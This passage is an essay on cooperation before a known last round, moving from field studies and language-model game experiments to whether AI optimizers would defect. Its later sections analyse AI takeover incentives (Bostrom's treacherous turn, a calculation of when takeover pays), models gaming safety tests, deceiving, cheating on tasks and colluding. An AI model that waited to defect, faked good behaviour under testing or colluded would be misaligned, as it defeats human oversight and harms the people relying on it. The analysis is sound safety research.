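In early 2008, violence followed Kenya's disputed presidential election. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021) report in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* that flower exports fell mainly because workers could not or did not come to work. Growers who could not fill every order had to choose which buyers to supply.

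Growers' deliveries during the crisis were highest in relationships of intermediate age and lower in both newer and older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this with a model in which a grower's reputation is what buyers believe about her reliability. A new relationship is not yet worth much. A buyer of many years has already made up his mind about the grower, so one bad month does little to change his opinion. In a relationship of intermediate age, the relationship is valuable and the buyer is still learning about the grower, so a delivery in a crisis can do the most to convince him.

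Neither loyalty nor the value of the relationship explains this pattern alone, because both should be greatest with the oldest customers, so the pattern is good evidence that growers cared about what buyers would conclude. In a 2011 version of the study, Macchiavello and Morjaria report that growers who kept their commitments during the crisis later had longer-lasting relationships, more orders and better prices. Buyers may have been rewarding their reliability, but better-run farms could also have coped better with the violence and attracted more business anyway.

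The crisis only threatened to end these relationships. An American Economic Association summary quotes Morjaria on the "anxiety" over whether the industry would recover and describes farmers eager to show visiting buyers that their farms had survived. Sales returned to normal the next season. The growers' behavior therefore shows that reputation can restrain people when the future is in doubt, but not what the growers would have done if they had known an order was their last.

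### Factories about to close

In some factories with an announced closing date, productivity rises as the date approaches. Backward induction predicts that workers will work less hard, because they know when their jobs will end and the company can no longer reward them with continued employment.

Bergman and Wigblad (1999), in *Workers' Last Performance*, studied four workplaces where closure was either announced or a looming possibility. Productivity rose surprisingly in all four, and they concluded that neither fear of management nor any action by managers could explain it. Magnus Hansson later examined factories' own production statistics and studied three companies in depth, through observation and interviews with managers, union representatives and employees. According to Innovations Report's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure*, his explanation is that workers eventually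 know what will happen to them in a closure, whereas layoffs at a company that stays open create uncertainty and conflict, which hurt productivity. The gains tend to come during the countdown to the last day, which usually follows a notice period, and this timing fits his explanation.

Certainty may remove a distraction, but it does not explain why people about to lose their jobs work well at all. They may do so out of pride, wanting to prove that the company is closing a good factory or to finish properly a job they have done for years. Pride does not depend on a later reward, so it should affect a worker about to retire as much as one who needs another job. Anger at an unfair decision could strengthen this pride, but it could just as easily lead to sabotage.

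Severance terms can produce the same behavior even if workers take no pride in their work. Suppose slacking off for the last month is worth $500 to a worker, and the company offers a $2,000 bonus if she meets her targets until the factory closes. If slacking off has more than a one-in-four chance of losing her the bonus, she will keep working. Her effort is then not evidence of a norm, because the bonus has changed the payoffs of the last round. A researcher could check this by comparing factories that offered such bonuses with those that did not.

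Hope of a new job makes V positive again, since a former manager may recommend a good worker or hire her elsewhere. If this hope keeps workers productive, those who already have another job or plan to retire should slow down first. Workers may also hope to save the factory, which is especially plausible where closure was only a threat and high productivity might persuade the owners to change their minds. Those workers may not have believed they were in an endgame.

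Looser supervision could raise output even if nobody tries harder. Before one Swedish factory closed, managers gave up control and workers began to manage themselves. The workers may have known better ways to organize production and now had the freedom to use them. If so, the factory could have made the same gain years earlier, and the approaching closure mattered only because it made managers step back.

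The figures may also improve because the workforce and its tasks change. In a factory with 100 employees, for example, 80 might make ten units a day each while the other 20 train recruits and develop new products. Daily output is 800 units, or eight per employee. A factory about to close needs neither recruits nor new products. If those 20 people leave first, output per employee rises to ten, a gain of 25 percent, although nobody works harder. The average also rises if the least productive workers leave early, and falls if the most productive ones quickly find other jobs.

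Performance sometimes falls before a workplace closes. *The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance* (2016) examines a German bakery chain that decided to sell or close 57 of its worst-performing shops, out of 193. Staff in different shops learned of the decision at different times, which made it possible to separate the effect of the news from other changes. Sales fell by 21 percent after the announcement that a shop would close, but by only 6 percent after the announcement that it would be sold.

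The difference is what we would expect if employees cared about their reputation. Employees of a shop with a new owner may keep their jobs, so they still have a reason to impress the owner. But customers could also have reacted, for example by switching to another bakery once they heard that theirs was closing. The bakery results are also hard to compare with the factory results, because sales depend on how staff treat customers and on whether customers come in, while factory output depends more directly on employees' work.

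The factory studies rarely separate these explanations, so they are weak evidence for any particular norm. They do show that effort need not collapse when the last day is known, although the bakery chain shows that performance sometimes falls substantially.

### What the records leave out

Few field records let researchers calculate the temptation to defect as easily as they can in *Golden Balls*. A subcontractor's gain from cutting corners depends on her costs, which she has no reason to reveal. Researchers also seldom know whether people believed the relationship was ending, or how likely they thought it was that a defection would be discovered. Without this information, researchers can't distinguish a worwho stays honest because she expects a reference from one who would have stayed honest anyway. Studies of retiring legislators, departing chief executives and online sellers about to leave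 a marketplace have the same difficulty, and the effects of the approaching end vary from case to case.

Honest endings are also hard to find in the records. A subcontractor who overcharges on her last job may leave behind lawyers' letters and a court case, while one who finishes it properly leaves no record of a dispute. Anyone who collects examples of relationships that ended badly will therefore overestimate how often people defect at the end. Defections that nobody notices also go unrecorded, which could cause an underestimate.

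Whether an employee in China counted as honest could depend on which record researchers used. An employee who locked a wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner counted as dishonest when researchers looked only at emails, but as honest when they went back to collect the wallet.

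## Language models in games with a known last round

A language model, an AI system that produces text in response to a written prompt, can play a repeated game if an experimenter puts the rules and the earlier moves into the prompt. This avoids some of the problems with field records, because the experimenter knows exactly what information the model was given about the last round and can run the same match many times. What the payoffs mean to a model is less clear, since nobody pays it.

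### Three patterns over ten rounds

The broadest test so far is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, in which group members decide how much to put into a shared pot. The prompt gave the current round and the total number of rounds. It labeled the moves with letters such as J and F so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the choice.

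The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in ten-round cooperation games for some Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT) models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
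| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of their matches in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54 percent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

The standard prisoner's dilemma in this experiment had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against tit for tat, a model earns 30 points by cooperating in all ten rounds, 32 by defecting only in the last, and 14 by always defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of defecting only in the last round therefore scores highest against such an opponent, two points more than cooperating to the end. GPT-5 Nano played close to the backward induction strategy and earned less than half of the points it could have.

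Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building theory of Kreps and colleagues. The text that the Gemini 3 models wrote before each choice fits this reading. They often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to terms about strategy and defection in round 10. But Gemini 3 Pro played only against simple programmed opponents, and a tit-for-tat program never defects early in anticipation of the last round, so the model had no reason to defect before round 10. Two copies of the model playing each other might have had a reason, so the result doesn't show whether cooperation between them would unravel.

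Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, since they wrote about fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso also allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. That second explanation is weak for round 10, where a player only has to notice that 5 is more than 3. A third possibility is that the models had no particular reason to try to score points. Affonso's sample prompt contains the payoffs and a request for a choice, but no goal.

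### What the last-round rates measure

Most of Claude Opus 4.6's drop from 100 to 57 percent cooperation probably came from its responses to opponents that defected, rather than from the approaching end of the match. The rates combine all opponents, including some that always defect. Over the whole match, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after a defection, so its average fell as it found out which opponents defected. Between round 9 and round 10, where an endgame effect should appear, the number of matches in which it cooperated went from 40 to 41 out of 72.

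If Opus 4.6 responded to its opponents in round 10 as it did on average, its 57 percent cooperation rate in that round implies that about 59 percent of them had cooperated in round 9. This is plausible, since more than half of the 13 programs it met in the prisoner's dilemmas never defect first. Opus 4.6 may have cooperated in the last round with nearly every opponent that was still cooperating. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so researchers can check this directly.

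The opponents also complicate the comparison with people. By the last round, most human players have a partner who has already defected or is about to, whereas a program playing tit for tat is still cooperating. Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10 to 20 percent, but Embrey and colleagues found only 3 to 4 percent among experienced players, which makes the Claude models look even more unusual. A fairer comparison than either figure is with the resilient cooperators of Mao and colleagues, the 38 percent of players who refused to defect first.

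The ten cooperation games also differ in ways that matter for the last round. In one, the El Farol game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Backward induction does not predict zero cooperation there, because the best choice depends on how many others go. In the harshest of the prisoner's dilemmas, a player earns 7 points for defecting on a cooperator, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points per round instead of the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. Some choices that count as defection could therefore be part of a cooperative plan.

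Affonso ran the nine most advanced models only once against each program in each game, to save money. One passage lists as few as seven matches per advanced model, but Opus 4.6's last-round rate of 56.9 percent fits the 72 matches listed for it elsewhere. With 72 matches, sampling error gives that rate a range of roughly 45 to 68 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was zero in 61 matches, so chance cannot explain the difference between the two models.

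### Changes from one version to the next

A developer's next model may play the last round quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 percent of last rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59 percent, although their rates over all ten rounds were almost the same, at 69 and 71 percent. A company that tested only average cooperation before switching versions would have missed the change.

Averages over all rounds have also changed greatly. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline compares GPT-4o Mini with the even smaller GPT-5 Nano. Within the same class, the rate fell eightfold for Mini models and tenfold for Nano models. It was back to 48.4 percent for the larger GPT-5.4.

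Google's models moved in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 percent. But cooperation fell from 56.2 percent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent in its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's four most advanced models were all close to 70 percent, while two versions of its cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 were near 40. Affonso thinks larger models may have more capacity to represent cooperative norms. But part of the gap may come from the opponents. Haiku also played against other language models, many of which defected. Its opponents cooperated in only half of the rounds, while Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72 percent.

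Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to training, and suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on written principles produces more consistent behavior. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the models differ in many other ways. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, and last-round rates varied so much between neighboring versions that they are a poor guide to how the newest models would play.

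### Small models told when the game ends

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether resilient cooperators also sustain cooperation among language models. They used five small, openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each group had five copies of one model, and every pair played a ten-round match in each episode. They told each copy in the prompt exactly how many rounds there would be and instructed it to maximize its total score. The copies also saw what had happened in earlier episodes, but not who had done it.

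In some groups, two of the five copies were told to be "resilient cooperators" and not to defect just because the end was near. People in Mao and colleagues' experiment had chosen to play this way themselves. Because the copies were instructed to, the version with models can only show how the other copies respond to such cooperators, not how common they are.

The models' cooperation did not unravel the way people's does. The models often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, or defected early for no obvious reason, so the round of first defection was less informative.

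When resilient cooperators were present, uninstructed copies of the three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated about 9 percentage points more often and first defected 0.6 rounds later. This improvement came almost entirely from two of the three, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Uninstructed copies of the other two models cooperated about 10 points less often and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier.

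The written reasoning suggests that some early defections did not come from backward induction. In round 3 of a 30-round match, Qwen3-8B let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more, so it defected. This is correct for a single round but leaves out how the opponent will respond in the next 27.

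Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. Qwen3-8B cooperated more, waited longer before first defecting in the ten-round group matches, and distinguished more sharply between generous and exploitative opponents. The reminder would have taught nothing to a player that defected because it had solved the whole game backward. Early defection by a model therefore does not prove deep reasoning, even when it matches the theoretical prediction exactly.

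In a separate test of reputation, the models played single rounds against strangers with a public score from −5 to +5, based on how often the strangers had recently cooperated. The models were told either that their own choice would go on a public record for future opponents to see or that it would remain anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when they expected a record, and the other models 3.9 points more often. In the condition g > δqV, the promise of a record raised q, the chance that others find out.

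In the anonymous rounds, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against strangers with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. An opportunist would have reason to do this, since the most trustworthy partners are the most likely to cooperate and so the most profitable to exploit. But the effect was small, and Jung and colleagues describe it as a minor deviation from the general pattern that the models cooperated more with strangers who had better scores.

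In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found models that did not react to the last round. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A player who cares only about their own tokens should contribute nothing, because they lose 0.6 tokens for each one they contribute.

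People who played this game in St. Gallen reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round on average. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When Teo added "This is the final round" to the prompt, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at four of five settings for the randomness of its answers.

The largest model did respond to the kind of game it was in, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the prompt described an 80 percent chance of another round than when it announced a fixed length. It also raised its contribution when told the others would contribute more, about as steeply as human conditional cooperators do. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate indefinite games with more cooperation but did not work out what its position in a particular game implied. Since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1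 did drop to almost zero in Affonso's last rounds, Teo suggests this ability may appear only in more capable models.

### More reasoning, less cooperation?

If more capable models recognize the last round and then defect, longer reasoning might also make models more likely to defect. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this in games with a single round, which resemble a last round because nothing follows. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it had to go through 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop.

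In a single-round prisoner's dilemma run 100 times with each model, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 16 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times, but its reasoning version did so only 3 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, cooperating 100 times without extended thinking and 96 times with it. So reasoning does not lead every model to defect, and its effect may depend on the goals the model learned in training.

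In Affonso's repeated games, reasoning had little effect on how often models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5 to 26.5 percent. This may be because thinking ahead can reveal both that defecting is better in the last round and that cooperating is better before then. Even without thinking mode, the models usually wrote some reasoning before they chose, so the two conditions differed less than it seems.

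Ability alone cannot explain why some models cooperate so much more than others. On Affonso's measure of strategic depth, which uses games such as the centipede, the 25 models scored between 0.54 and 0.90, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

### Centipede games

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models play two centipede games. The pot started at 40 and grew by 40 at each of six moves, and whoever stopped took three-quarters of it. If nobody stopped, the players split the pot equally in one version and got nothing in the other.

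GPT-5.1 passed at every move of the equal-sharing version, including the last. Passing on the last move was clear cooperation, because it left GPT-5.1 with half the pot instead of three-quarters and there was no later move to gain from. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, stopped at every opportunity from the third move on. Saponara and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had reduced the earlier model's tendency to please users. When they told models to act more generously toward the other player, the models generally passed more often.

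Some of the smaller models stopped at almost every opportunity, as backward induction prescribes. But two of them, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, usually failed a comprehension test on the rules, so their choices are poor evidence of strategic insight. Saponara and colleagues also ran all the models without reasoning and used the probabilities of the answer's first token, so a model that could reason first might have chosen differently.

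### Games with a hidden last round

A language model cannot reason backward from the last round without information about when the game ends. Experimenters can easily overlook this when they fix the number of rounds in the software but leave it out of the prompt.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected a mistake in their own work. They had first described a prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain length and a known maximum, and judged the models' cooperation against backward induction. In fact, every match lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but not the total. The models could reasonably have expected the game to continue, so cooperating in round 15 did not depart from the theory.

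The first version also contained a decline in cooperation that looked like an endgame effect but was largely a recording error. The experiment limited the length of each response, and the reasoning model Kimi K2 often reached the limit before giving an answer. The software recorded these empty answers as defections in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 choices. The recorded cooperation rate across all models fell to 76 percent. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted only real answers, the rate stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the last round.

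Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games, but they hid the length to avoid endgame effects and told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 models. These results show how reasoning models affect cooperation in a continuing group, but they don't measure defection before a known end.

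### Results that depend on the wording

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt always described the player as strategic and eager to maximize its payoff, but the format of the description varied between plain prose, a bulleted list and a table.

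GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when given the bulleted list than when given the prose, a larger difference than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Ye and colleagues also found that describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while changing how the prompt presented the earlier moves had little effect.

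Affonso reduced one source of this problem by using neutral letters and varying their order. Affonso also planned to test other cover stories, goals and personalities but did not do so at scale. The three endgame patterns are therefore findings about these models under one style of prompt. A stronger test would repeat the last round with several equivalent wordings and check whether Opus still cooperates and Gemini still defects.

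### Simulated businesses

A business simulation such as Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business, would be closer to the work that companies want AI agents to do. If the model knows which day is the last, researchers can check whether it treats customers and suppliers worse as that day approaches.

Profit alone would not reveal this. An agent that stops ordering stock near the end is acting sensibly, because unsold drinks will be worthless to it. Refusing a refund it owes or leaving a supplier unpaid would be defection. An overall refund rate could hide such defection, since an agent that paid 97 refunds and refused the last three would still have a 97 percent record. Researchers would need to present the same refund request in the middle of the simulation and on the last day, and compare the answers with those of an agent that expects the business to continue.

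## Whether an AI optimizer would be restrained in the same way

An AI optimizer takes whatever action best serves its objective and does not value cooperation for its own sake. A chess program, for example, will give up its queen whenever that improves its chance of winning. Today's language models are harder to classify. They learned from human writing, and their developers trained them to be helpful and honest, so they may have acquired cooperative habits that serve no further goal. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round, while the most advanced Claude models often did, so Gemini played more like an optimizer.

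### Norms

An optimizer has no norms unless somebody builds them into its objective. Without them, its β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is zero, so it defects in an isolated last round for any positive g. But developers can train a system to be averse to betrayal, and that aversion can restrain it just as a felt aversion restrains a person. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an aligned AI this way, with an aversion to seizing control from people that outweighs anything it could gain by doing so.

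If training in effect subtracts 5 points when an AI cheats a partner, it prevents only defections that gain less than 5. A penalty that grows with the harm, as in inequality aversion, also prevents defection at high stakes. Testers may be unable to tell the two apart, because a penalty of 5 and a penalty of 5,000 both prevent cheating that gains 2.

Trained norms may last. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. However, further training can remove a norm without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model on simulated businesses and rewards profit, runs in which the model keeps a customer's deposit on the last day score higher, so training makes that behavior more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which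 pressures in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, make a trait spread. This could help developers notice early that a norm is weakening.

Competition between models can have the same effect. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers AI variants that spread faster when they keep more resources for themselves. Alignment then lasts only while someone reliably sanctions the misaligned variants, for example by retiring them.

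Instructions can easily weaken a norm in existing models. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception before OpenAI released it in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and that the goals in its instructions significantly influenced how much it deceived. Instructions can also push people to break norms, but an employer cannot rewrite an employee's goals before every task.

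### Reputation

Reputation can restrain a player who isn't kind, so its effect should carry over to an AI more easily. The condition for defecting, g > δqV, applies to any player that cares about what happens after the match. An AI whose objective is its score on the current task doesn't care about that, so its V is zero even if exposure would ruin its developer.

An AI whose goals extend beyond its current task or conversation has something to protect. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without any prompting, what effect its behavior in training would have on later models. Its apparent aim was to preserve the goals it thought its developers wanted, but a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and preserve its own goals for later. Long-term goals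 can therefore discourage small betrayals but make a large one more attractive.

Thousands of copies of a model may be at work at once, and one exposed betrayal is evidence about all of them, so the model has more to lose by defecting. Suppose a model serves 1,000 clients, each worth 10 to it in future dealings. If exposure drives away every client instead of only the one it cheated, V rises from 10 to 10,000. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the expected loss from defecting rises from 4.5 to 4,500.

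This deters a copy only if it counts the other copies' losses as its own. It also fails if all the copies reach their last round together, perhaps because the developer has announced the model's retirement date. They are then like Bernheim and Whinston's firms when all their markets close on the same day. The developer still has a reputation to protect, so it has reason to watch the copies more closely as that date approaches.

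### A gain a hundred times larger

With g = 1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, V had to exceed about 2.2 to deter a last-round defection. If the gain is 100, V must exceed about 222, and even certain exposure only lowers that to about 111. An endless relationship worth 1 per period has a V of only 10 at this discount factor. Even if exposure were certain, δ would have to exceed 0.99 for such a relationship to deter the defection.

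A player restrained only by reputation can therefore have an excellent record and still do a lot of damage. Suppose an AI finishes 1,000 jobs, each for a different client who would certainly notice cheating and could offer future work with a V of 10. The AI could gain 1 from each of 990 jobs and 100 from each of the other ten by cheating at the end, and the client would lose whatever the AI gained. Since δqV is 9, the AI cheats only in the ten large jobs. It has been honest in 99 percent of endings, but its clients have lost 1,000 in total, slightly more than the 990 they would have lost if it had cheated in only the small jobs.

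Testers who offered this AI only small temptations would find nothing wrong. Many people would behave better than the AI when offered large ones, judging by the game show *Golden Balls*, where about 45 percent of finalists still chose to split the large jackpots.

### The treacherous turn

Reputation cannot restrain a defection that leaves nobody able to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this case in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. In his scenario, a weak AI cooperates because its operators could shut it down, and it cooperates more reliably as it gets better at predicting what they will object to. Once it is strong enough to win, it pursues its own goals. Even if everybody learns of the betrayal, so that q is 1, V is zero because nobody can withhold future cooperation or switch the AI off.

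An AI's good behavior is weak evidence that it isn't planning to defect later. Until the chance to defect comes, an AI waiting for it behaves the same as an AI that would never take it. The same problem arises in the model of Kreps and colleagues, where the partner of a selfish player who always imitates tit for tat can't tell from his moves that he is selfish.

Saklakov calculates when an AI would gain by taking over. In each period, the AI earns r and faces a chance p of shutdown, but it can take over by giving up C once, which removes that risk forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p at 1 percent, staying under human control is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r − C, so the AI takes over if C is less than about 49r. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI stays under control even if C is zero, because staying is worth 9.2r and taking over is worth 9r.

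The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the more patient AI would need a slightly better than even chance of success to attempt one, even if the attempt had no other downside. But the model counts safety from shutdown as the only benefit, and a real takeover could also bring the AI more resources.

Saklakov also shows that if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, and both sides know this, no stable peace exists. Peace unravels as cooperation does under backward induction, but with far more at stake than one round's payoff. People who foresee the attack will shut the AI down first, and an AI that foresees the shutdown has reason to attack sooner.

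#### Is trade worth more than victory?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reply that even a self-interested AI may prefer trading with people to defeating them. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does, while a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A contract not to attack would be useless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack, but small contracts are enforceable. If the law let AIs own property and make contracts, an AI could, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

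This argument also has an endgame problem. An AI keeps the gains from its past trades whether or not it attacks, so it should compare the 5,000 from attacking with the value of the remaining trades. If the number of trades is fixed and known, fewer than 1,667 will eventually remain, and attacking will then be worth more than continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a relationship with no predetermined number of rounds.

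Discounting makes the requirement stricter. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day and expects its developer to replace it in a year can expect to gain only 1,095. The requirement would be easier to meet if each trade were worth more or if the AI cared about its successors' gains.

How long an AI would need people is also uncertain. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can survive even if AIs are better than people at everything. An AI short of computing power could still gain by paying people to maintain servers while it did more valuable work. This no longer holds if the scarce resource is something people need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would have no incentive to cooperate if it could defeat people easily and had nothing to gain from their work.

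Mohseni adds that a peaceful bargain can still leave people worse off than before AI. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive when people use them, so that people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before. If the AI cares nothing for them and no longer needs their help, they can get that quarter only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what the AI is able to produce. The same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output as the AI grows more productive. Mohseni also cites Barnett's (2024) counterargument that an AI has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them. That may be true if the AI has all it wants, but not if people are using resources it could use.

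### Counting rounds and collecting small gains

Limits on reasoning are the restraint least likely to apply to an AI optimizer. A computer can easily count rounds, and an optimizer has no reason to pass up a small gain. It would settle for slightly less than the best, like the players in Radner's theory, only if the effort of finding a better plan outweighed the gain. Once one copy of the optimizer has found the plan, the others can use it with almost no effort.

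A system may learn to defect early without reasoning about the end of the game. Suppose a developer trains it on its score in matches against copies of itself. Versions that defect one round before their partners earn more, so training favors them. If defection moved one round earlier every ten matches, as it did among the students in Embrey and colleagues' study, cooperation in a thousand-round match would unravel completely after 10,000 matches, a small number for a computer simulation.

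Real work is more complicated than a ten-round game, and even a very capable system could not calculate the exact best plan for a long business relationship. This difficulty might delay its defection in the middle of the relationship, but in the last round the system only has to determine that g is positive.

### Facing people

Doubt about the other player should restrain an optimizer almost as well as it restrains a selfish person. In the ten-round example, waiting until the last round to defect beats permanent defection if more than 10 percent of partners are conditional cooperators, and Mao and colleagues found that 38 percent were. An optimizer playing against people like these should therefore cooperate for most of the match and defect near the end.

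People may stop cooperating sooner if they know they are playing against an AI optimizer. Once everyone knows that one player is selfish, cooperation unravels even if the other is fair-minded.

Letting the person move second in each round can prevent this. The optimizer then gains by cooperating in the last round if the chance that she will cooperate in return is above ℓ/(1 + ℓ), or one half when ℓ = 1. In business, the AI would deliver first and the customer would pay afterward, which moves the temptation to cheat to the customer. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, only 21 percent of second movers returned cooperation in the last round, so the AI would probably benefit from an enforceable contract too.

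### Two optimizers, or two copies

If two optimizers each know that the other is an optimizer, each can rule out that the other is a conditional cooperator. If the other premises of backward induction also hold, both defect from the first round.

Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that two players who reason identically about a symmetrical game will reach the same answer, so each is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. He called players who cooperate for this reason superrational. When he put a one-round dilemma to 20 acquaintances, 14 defected.

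Ken Binmore calls this kind of argument the fallacy of the twins. A player's choice may match her twin's, but it does not cause the twin's choice. Defecting earns more whatever the twin does. Defenders answer that her choice is still good evidence of what the twin will do, and that she should take this evidence into account.

The dispute matters more for AI than for people, because two copies of a program that receive the same input, with no randomness, really will make the same choice. Suppose a copy treats its own choice as evidence and puts the chance of a match at r. Cooperating then earns r − (1 − r)ℓ on average and defecting earns (1 − r)(1 + g), so it cooperates if

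r > (1 + g + ℓ)/(2 + g + ℓ).

The minimum r for cooperation is 75 percent when g = ℓ = 1 and about 99 percent when g is 100. Copies at work rarely receive the same input. One may be acting for a buyer and the other for a seller, and a small difference in their instructions could bring r below 99 percent. A copy that considers only what its choice causes will defect however high r is. Greater intelligence does not settle whether an optimizer will reason this way, since capable philosophers disagree about whether it is right to do so.

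Copies could also cooperate by reading each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to a different one, even in a single round. This requires a guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that will make the other's choice.

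Cooperation between copies of an AI can be bad for people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, treats collusion between AI systems as a major type of risk. When one copy audits another's accounts, for example, the public would be better off if the two could not trust each other.

### Is this really the last round?

An optimizer that can count may still doubt what it has been told about the end. The round may not be the last, or the whole situation may be a test. Let t be the chance of this and L what the AI would then lose by defecting. It defects only if

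(1 − t)g > tL.

With L = 20, a 5 percent chance of a test is enough to deter it when g = 1, but the chance would have to be 83 percent when g = 100.

There is some evidence that this doubt affects current models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line cut cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative, and it also means that the newer model cheated nearly five times as often without that line.

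Doubt about being tested will restrain a model less if the model learns to recognize tests reliably, because it can then also tell when it is not being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. A model that recognizes a test may still behave badly. OpenAI notes that such a model may wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

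### Paying an AI not to defect

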